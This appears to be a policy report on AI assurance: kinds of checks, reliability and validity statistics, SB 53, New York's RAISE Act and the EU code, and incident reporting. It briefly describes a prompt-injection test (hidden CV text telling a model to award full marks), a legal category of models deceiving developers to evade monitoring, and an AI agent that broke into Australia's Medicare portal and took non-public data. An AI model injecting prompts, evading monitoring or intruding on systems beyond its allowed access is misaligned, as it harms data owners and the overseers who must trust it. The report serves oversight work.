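# Which AI assurance mechanisms are ready for regulators to rely on

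## What AI assurance is and who carries it out

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations and reporting the result to people who must rely on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The practice comes from accounting. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an outside accountant inspects them and publishes an opinion. Product safety and cyber security have similar arrangements, and governments are now trying to build them for AI.

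The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, adopted the accountants' list of five elements that assurance needs in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The first element is a relationship between three parties: the one responsible for the subject being checked, the practitioner who checks it and the user who relies on the conclusion. The other four are a subject that people can measure consistently, a set of criteria, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. An engineer who tests a model but shares the result with nobody is therefore not providing assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) also excludes consulting work from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for checks on matters other than past financial results.

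### Why a regulator needs it

The developer of an AI system holds most of the evidence about it, including the training data, the unreleased versions, the logs, and the record of who approved the launch and why. Everyone else sees only the public product and whatever the company chooses to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would only partly help. Some details are legitimate trade secrets, and others would help attackers get around the safeguards. Some systems are used only inside the company. Regulators also can't rely on the company's own assessment, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to conclude that it is safe.

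A regulator can send in its own staff. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the testers found safety problems which the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders with access can find safety problems, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Brundage and colleagues also argue for private auditors, because governments alone may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such checks, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

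Bringing in a private assessor also leaves the access problem unsolved. Assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to get the information they need. Clients worry about commercial secrets and often do not know what an assessor needs to see, so they may share too little or too much.

### Six kinds of check on one hiring tool

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV, along with the vendor's scoring instructions, to a general-purpose language model trained by a large developer rather than by the vendor. A recruiter then sees a ranked list.

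An evaluation measures what the tool does under set conditions. The vendor might run 5,000 old applications through it and count how often applicants whom recruiters judged qualified rank near the top.

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries in a structured search for an AI system's bad behaviour. A tester might hide a line of white text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) points out that the label covers different exercises. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a test of a specific safeguard may work better with specialists and a fixed protocol.

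An impact assessment is a forecast the employer makes before using the tool. It sets out whom the tool could affect, such as applicants with career gaps, how it could affect them, and what the employer will do about it.

An audit is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. An outside firm could take a year of the tool's rankings, check whether the gap between the selection rates of men and women stayed within a threshold fixed in advance, and report the result.

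Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements, for example that the vendor's way of managing AI risk meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that the certifier is competent and impartial, and it does not assess the hiring tool. StandardsPortal, a site of the American National Standards Institute, defines both as third-party statements, so the vendor may test its own tool but cannot certify it.

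### What, who and against what

Regulators can learn very little from the name of the mechanism. A regulator who hears that the hiring tool "passed an audit" still has to ask what the auditor examined, who the auditor was, and what counted as passing.

The auditor may have examined the model, the deployed system (the model plus the vendor's instructions, filters and settings) or the organisation. A clean result for one does not carry over to the others. The developer's model might treat men's and women's CVs alike when tested on its own, but not once the vendor's instructions tell it to favour unbroken employment. Treating a result for one as if it covered another is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, and they describe several ways it can happen. The vendor may change a filter after the audit, so that the deployed system is no longer the one the auditor tested, even though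 the model is the same. Or the auditor may examine the flagship product but miss a riskier version made for one customer.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the best unit to audit, but they are writing about frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The conclusion needs adjusting for a hiring tool, because so much of the harm depends on the setting. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the employer's applicants, and the vendor that knows the hiring side has to take the model largely on trust. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on, and that auditing the model does not replace checks in the sector that uses it.

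*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, provides the standard terms for who does the checking. A first party is whoever provides the thing under assessment, here the vendor. A second party has a user's interest in it, as the employer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who runs internal audits on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, because control matters more than employment. ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce consumer protection law among the bodies that represent users, so such a regulator can count as a second party if it does its own testing of the tool.

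*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classifies an auditor that has a contract with the company as a second party, and only a reviewer without one as a third party. An audit firm that the vendor pays but does not control is therefore a third party in the ISO/IEC sense and a second party in the paper's sense. A law that requires a "third-party audit" without defining the term could mean either. Below, "third party" has its ISO/IEC sense, and payment is a separate concern about impartiality. ISO/IEC define impartiality as objectivity about the outcome and distinguish it from independence, which means freedom from another's control. Bogen suggests more practical things to look at: whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask, and how much of the answer is disclosed.

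The criteria may come from a law, a standard or the developer's own promise. Suppose the vendor has promised only that the tool ignores applicants' names. An auditor could confirm that it does, even if the tool ranks older applicants lower because of their graduation dates. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is of little use to that buyer. Laws tend to cover what matters but in terms that are too general. Under a ban on discrimination, two competent auditors could choose different thresholds and reach different verdicts on the same rankings.

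The following are possible answers for the hiring tool. The pairings can vary. For example, the vendor could audit itself, or the employer could commission the red teaming.

| Mechanism | What it covers | Who does it | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The tool as sold | Vendor (first party) | Vendor's own accuracy target |
| Red teaming | The tool, including the model | Testers under the vendor's control (first party) | Vendor's promise that applicants cannot rig their scores |
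| Impact assessment | The tool in the employer's hands | Employer (second party) | Data protection or equality law |
| Audit | A year of rankings | Outside firm (third party) | A legal threshold for selection rates |
| Certification | The vendor's organisation | Certifier (third party) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | The certifier | National accreditation body (third party) | Requirements for certifiers |

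### From standard to regulator

A certificate on a vendor's website depends on work by several bodies. A standards body writes the requirement. An assessor tests, inspects or audits, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the assessor issues a statement. Later checks, which Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance, keep the statement valid. An accreditation body examines the assessor. The regulator decides the result's legal weight, for instance whether a vendor that follows a recognised standard is presumed to have complied with the law.

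Carnahan and Phelps warn that omitting any of these activities, or doing one badly, can affect confidence in the whole result. Several of these activities are weak in AI assurance.

Without a settled standard, each assessor chooses its own criteria, and a vendor can choose the most lenient assessor. In 2025, the UK government found that technical standards for AI were still being developed, which left it unclear what standards assessors should hold systems to. It also warned that certifying assurance methods too early could suggest that experts agree when they do not.

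Without accreditation, a buyer cannot easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one. The UK government counted more than 500 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, and third-party providers were a fairly small part of it. Certificates of competence in AI assurance were already on sale, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. UKAS was by then developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The hiring tool's vendor could then use a certifier whose competence UKAS had checked, but the certificate would cover how the vendor manages AI, not how the tool ranks people.

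If nobody monitors a system after it is certified, the certificate can remain in place after the system has changed. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. And if no regulator defines what companies must have checked, companies choose for themselves. CDEI warned in 2021 that firms could commission checks only on whatever most affects their reputation. The result would be misplaced trust, which is arguably worse for a regulator than knowing that nobody has checked the systems.

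The UK government judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of accrediting firms or certifying their methods, so it chose to build a profession first, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and perhaps later a register of individuals. A consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was leading that work in September 2026, according to *One year on*, an event notice from the technology trade association techUK. A code of ethics may improve the assessors, but it does not supply the missing technical standards.

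### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even with every body in place, an assessor can be more or less sure of a conclusion. Accountants define two grades of assurance by engagement risk, which is the chance that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

In a reasonable assurance engagement under the IAASB standard, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form. For the hiring tool, it might read, "In our opinion, the vendor's statement of selection rates is correct in all material respects." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a conclusion in negative form, such as "On the work we did, nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong." Although the two conclusions sound alike to a layman,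 the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, and reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. The definitions give no percentage for either level, and both depend on professional judgement.

"Limited" describes how thoroughly auditors check, not how much they cover. An auditor could give limited assurance about a whole company or reasonable assurance about a single figure.

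Regulators have a precedent in sustainability reporting, where most jurisdictions that require assurance, or soon will, start with limited assurance and plan to require a higher grade later. But both grades require suitable criteria, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A regulator that lacks standards therefore cannot solve the problem by accepting less certainty. For example, an auditor can give either grade of assurance that selection rates were calculated by a particular formula, but cannot properly give even limited assurance that a tool is fair without an agreed definition of fairness.

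Misstatements also include intentional falsehoods. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between what people believe an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor has agreed to do. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. The lowest is a form of limited assurance, and they concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

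### "Audit" and "assurance"

Organisations and researchers use the main assurance terms inconsistently. For the IAASB, an audit is one kind of assurance, usually reasonable assurance about financial statements. ISO/IEC use "audit" for any objective evaluation against requirements set beforehand, whoever does it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) treats an algorithmic audit as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use. Groves and colleagues note that many people use "audit" as a synonym for assurance, and Bogen finds that people use "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" just as loosely. Groves and colleagues apply "certification" to the qualifications of individual professionals, while standards bodies also certify products and organisations.

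In this report, "assurance" covers all the mechanisms discussed. An "audit" is a systematic check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. It may be internal, and it provides reasonable assurance only where the auditor says so. "Certification" refers to the certification of products, processes and organisations, unless the context is clearly about people.

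## How to judge whether a mechanism is ready for regulatory use

A regulator may know what an audit covered, who did it and what criteria it used, but still not know how much weight to give the result. This report uses six tests to judge this, and the set is the report's own synthesis. A mechanism needs a defined method, reliable results, evidence of validity, enough competent and independent assessors, access to the necessary evidence, and consequences for failing.

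Each of the six tests has a basis in published work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, refers to eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets five requirements for an assurance process, including clear instructions and empirical evidence that the process is usable and effective. That process aims to help organisations improve, and their participation may be voluntary. Regulators also have to deal with unwilling firms, so the six tests put more weight on independence and on what follows a failure.

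### A defined method

A method is defined if a second competent assessor could repeat the work from the written instructions. For the hiring tool, the instructions would have to specify which applicants to count, which groups to compare, how to treat missing data and how large a gap counts as a failure. NTIA, a US government agency, wants criteria for both auditors and audits, along with disclosure of scope and method. Brundage and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether audit reports give enough detail for someone with similar access to reproduce the findings.

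Many proposed methods are far from ready for regulatory use. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems rather than single components, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify a role for an auditor. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of frontier developers.

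### Reliable results

A check is reliable if repeating it, or having a different assessor do it, gives the same result. Cohen's kappa measures how often two assessors agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The simple percentage of cases on which they agree overstates reliability when both pass almost everything, because they would then agree most of the time by chance.

Imagine two auditors who each check the same 100 hiring tools, and each pass 90. They both pass 84 tools and both fail 4, so they agree on 88. If each had handed out 90 passes at random, they would on average have agreed on 81 passes (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 failure (0.1 × 0.1), or 82 tools in all. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

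κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

*CUAAudit* (2026), a comparison of AI models used as auditors, explains that kappa runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level. The 88% agreement here is much less impressive than it sounds, because each auditor failed ten tools but only four of them were the same. Each auditor therefore failed six tools that the other passed, and the vendors of those tools could have passed by hiring the other auditor. If each auditor had instead passed 50 tools and they had again agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76.

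The same thing happens with real data. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) compared an AI's classifications with a human's on several tasks. On one task they agreed 94% of the time and kappa was 0.71. On another they agreed 90% of the time, but kappa was 0.89. Kappa was higher on the second task because chance alone would have produced 10% agreement there, compared with 81% on the first.

Where assessors give grades instead of a pass or fail, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The choice of weights can change the result a lot. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which penalise large disagreements most heavily. One more match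 could have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87. The paper reports all these details and uses kappa only as corroboration, which seems right for seven cases. A regulator should ask for the raw counts along with any kappa.

Reliability also depends on what the assessors are scoring. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three AI judges score transcripts of AI behaviour and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two judges. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 when the judges rated bad behaviour such as sycophancy, but between −0.04 and 0.15 when they rated how realistic the test scenarios were.

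Better records may help assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point in 97%. They disagreed mostly where documents described a practice, such as vulnerability scanning, but contained nothing an assessor could inspect to confirm it was enforced.

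### Evidence of validity

A check is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. Agreement between auditors does not establish validity, because two auditors who use the same wrong formula will get the same wrong answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that are reliably valid. For a regulator, the most useful evidence of validity is the share of non-compliant firms that the check passes and the share of compliant firms that it fails.

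The table compares two audits of a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 30 of which are non-compliant. The first audit catches 60% of those 30 and wrongly fails 5% of the other 70. The second catches 90% of the non-compliant firms. The figures are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| | Audit catches 60% | Audit catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant firms that fail | 18 | 27 |
| Non-compliant firms that pass | 12 | 3 |
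| Compliant firms that fail | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Compliant firms that pass | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| All firms that pass | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| Non-compliant share of firms that pass | 15% | 4% |

The weaker audit still has some value. A firm picked at random has a 30% chance of being non-compliant, and a firm that passes has half that chance. But anyone who assumes that every firm that passes is compliant will be wrong about 15 times in 100.

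The meaning of a pass also depends on how common non-compliance is. If only 5 of the 100 firms were non-compliant, the weaker audit would pass 2 of them, and only about 2% of passing firms would be non-compliant. But it would also fail 3 non-compliant firms and nearly 5 compliant ones, so most failures would be mistakes. A regulator would then have more reason to trust a firm that passed than if non-compliance were common, but less reason to punish one that failed.

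Regulators rarely have these numbers for AI. Kim and colleagues find that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence of usability and effectiveness. They tried their own process on two real systems, a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They present the results as early evidence, and such a trial cannot show how many problems the process missed. They also assume, but do not test, that a well-run development process leads to better outcomes. Any mechanism that checks only a firm's procedures depends on the same assumption.

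A regulator could estimate the miss rate by giving auditors systems with planted faults, or by re-examining a random sample of firms that passed. Firms may learn what auditors check and fix only that, so the regulator would need to measure the rate again. Financial auditing is much older, but it has gaps in measurement too. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

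### Enough competent and independent assessors

A duty on hundreds of firms will not work if only a few people can carry out the method it requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs the same roles as the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. That standard is hard to meet, and in August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described third-party assessment as a new field with few organisations in it.

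Those organisations also need to be free to report unfavourable findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, though government institutes test models too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

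Rules on conflicts of interest only help if they cover the ties that could bias an evaluator. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, includes a check on evaluators' employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Closing those gaps would probably make evaluators more trustworthy, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the systems best, in a field already short of them.

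### Access to the necessary evidence

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. The hiring tool's auditor needs the rankings, the outcomes and the applicants' sex to check selection rates, but probably not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An assessor of a frontier developer may need the weights, internal test results and incident reports. Chiodo told Krywko that even a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

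But closer access can weaken independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors alongside a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access would weaken that incentive, because the company could no longer refuse access.

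### Consequences for failing

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to the people affected, compulsory fixes, and clearly assigned responsibilities.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the best evidence for her view. It covers 449 evaluation reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026 and identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only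 one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86%, but a regulator relying on the public record could not tell which of those problems had been fixed.

Assessors need to face consequences too. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could take away an auditor's credential for poor work.

### Three regulatory uses

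How strictly to apply the tests depends on what the regulator will do with the result, and the stakes rise across three uses.

Gathering information is the least demanding regulatory use. A regulator might ask every vendor of hiring tools to report how it tests for bias. Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm, because the regulator can ask again or compare answers.

A regulator may also want to show that a firm carried out a duty. If the law tells employers to assess a tool's effects before using it, a check can establish that an employer did so on time and covered the required topics, but not that the tool is fair.

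Deciding whether to allow or block a release demands the most from a mechanism, because a mistake either exposes the public to harm or keeps a sound product off the market. Bogen notes that assessments against defined standards can trigger compulsory fixes or control access to a market, which is fair only if the standards and the measurements are good enough.

| Test | Gathering information | Showing that a duty was carried out | Allowing or blocking a release |
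|---|---|---|---|
| Defined method | Firms answer the same questions | Written steps that another assessor can repeat | Written steps and a pass mark fixed in advance |
| Reliable results | Useful | Assessors agree on whether the firm did the work | Assessors reach the same verdict |
| Evidence of validity | Reports are broadly accurate | Records show what really happened | Known error rates for the harm in question |
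| Assessors | The firm itself may be enough | Someone outside the firm's control checks at least a sample | Enough independent assessors for every release |
| Access | What the firm reports, with a right to ask for more | Records and staff | The version for release, plus records and staff |
| Consequences | Penalties for silence or false reports | Orders to do the work properly | No release until the firm fixes the problem |

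The audit that catches 60% of non-compliant firms would be a good source of information, since it would point the regulator to 18 of the 30, but a poor basis for approval, because the other 12 would receive an official pass. In practice, a regulator may collect audit reports for information while the public takes them as clearance.

### What technology readiness levels miss

Engineers already judge readiness using technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s. The usual scale has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the finished system has succeeded in real operation. Ratings depend on demonstrated use rather than promised performance, and most of the audit methods in the scoping review would rate near the bottom.

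But the technology readiness scale was made for technologies whose operators want to find faults, and an audited firm may prefer that nobody finds them. Auditors could also call a bias audit proven in operation after carrying it out thousands of times, even if it missed most of the bias, because each completed audit looks like a success. The scale also doesn't measure whether there are enough independent assessors or whether anyone acts on a failure.

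*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) offers a maturity ladder for AI assurance frameworks, with 22 yes-or-no questions about governance, operations and audit. It has a useful rule that a framework cannot be credited with continuous auditing without continuous data, however well it scores elsewhere. Similarly, in the six tests, strong reliability does not make up for missing validity. But the ladder's upper levels reward machine-readable evidence and continuous monitoring, which do not ensure that a firm is monitoring the right thing.

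A mechanism that is ready for one kind of system may not be ready for a new kind. Model risk management, the discipline banks use to check their statistical models, is among the most mature assurance practices. Yet, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes, the 2026 revision of its guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

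### Why a legal requirement is not enough

A law can require a mechanism before it is ready to use. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing legal force separately from clarity, resources and implementation, because a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its operation depends partly on technical standards that were still incomplete. In June 2026 the EU postponed duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

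A law can also take effect on time but achieve little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

There is still a case for legislating early, because a law can grant access, set penalties, and create steady demand that gives people a reason to train as assessors. But it can't make a check valid. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A regulator in that position could first require audits to gather information, use the results to measure how often auditors disagree and what they miss, and make releases depend on the audits only once those error rates are low enough.

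## Published safety frameworks and incident reports

A developer's own account of its work is the easiest thing for a regulator to request. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for two kinds of document from frontier developers. A safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, and an incident report describes something that went wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs that a consensus is forming around published frameworks.

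Developers write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, so neither is an independent check, but auditors can use both. A framework gives them criteria to check against. For example, if a company promises to test whether every new model could help someone make biological weapons, an auditor can later check whether it did. Incident reports provide evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Without these documents, an auditor would have to guess what the company meant to do and what had gone wrong.

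### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The framework covers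 ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a framework with very little outside assessment could arguably comply. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Models that stay inside the company don't require a transparency report, but a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential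 summary of its risk assessments for them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
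- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives voluntary promises legal force they previously lacked. But the maximum fine for one violation is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and less for larger ones. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they also have to report incidents.

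SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks and report dangers or violations to the authorities. Their reports may be the most valuable information the law produces, because the company does not write them.

### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final version moves closer to California's law and shares some of its key definitions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the revenue threshold for large developers as $500 million, the same as California's. Large developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, much as in California. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, they must also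 file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for its oversight.

Law firms' summaries disagree about the fines under New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which covers the amended law, mentions a cap of $1 million per violation.

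The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under the code as published in July 2025, developers of such models write a safety and security framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The office receives the full documents, but the public may get only summaries. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

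| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations |
| At release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Report to the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
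| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of yearly sales |

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the two periods may start at different times. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, California's runs from the discovery of an incident and New York's from the developer's determination that one occurred. Suppose a company notices a model behaving strangely on day 1 and concludes on day 20 that this was a critical safety incident. Its New York report would be due on day 23. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the California report could be due on day 16 if the word means noticing the event, or on day 35 if it means recognising that the event was a critical safety incident.

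A company that has already decided an event qualifies for reporting should be able to write the report in three days, because little is required. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's list is the same. The usual argument for a longer deadline is that a company knows little in the first few days and may send the regulator something wrong. That is less persuasive for such a short report, and California lets developers amend a report later. An early warning also gives others a chance to protect themselves.

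### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

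The table lists the actual events alongside the latest dates a report would have been due if the American deadlines had applied. The due dates are based on the assumption that the deadlines would have run from when OpenAI's security team documented the breach, which it had done by August 12.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Agent breaches the portal | 0 |
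| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach | 54 |
| August 15 | *A 72-hour deadline would expire* | 57 |
| August 27 | *A 15-day deadline would expire* | 69 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

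A 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and a 15-day rule by 14. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out only by reviewing what Information Age reports were "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from the AI incident tracking site Bot Mutiny, this review followed another incident in July, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So investigating one incident can reveal others. But a deadline that starts at discovery does not push a company to look for incidents, and may even slightly discourage it from looking. SB 53 leaves detection to the developer's framework, which must describe how the company identifies incidents.

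The breach would probably not have been reportable in California anyway. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and nobody appears to have been hurt, so none of the four definitions of a reportable incident seems to fit. Even if the breach had been reportable, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 allows the state to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation the model attacked.

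A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Senior officials heard about the breach nine days later. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

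Services Australia's staff could confirm that the vulnerability existed. Checking OpenAI's statement that the agent took no personal information is harder, and would probably require logs from both the agent and Services Australia. Regulators can use an incident report to decide where to look, but someone other than the reporting company still has to establish whether the report is complete.

### The first year of SB 53

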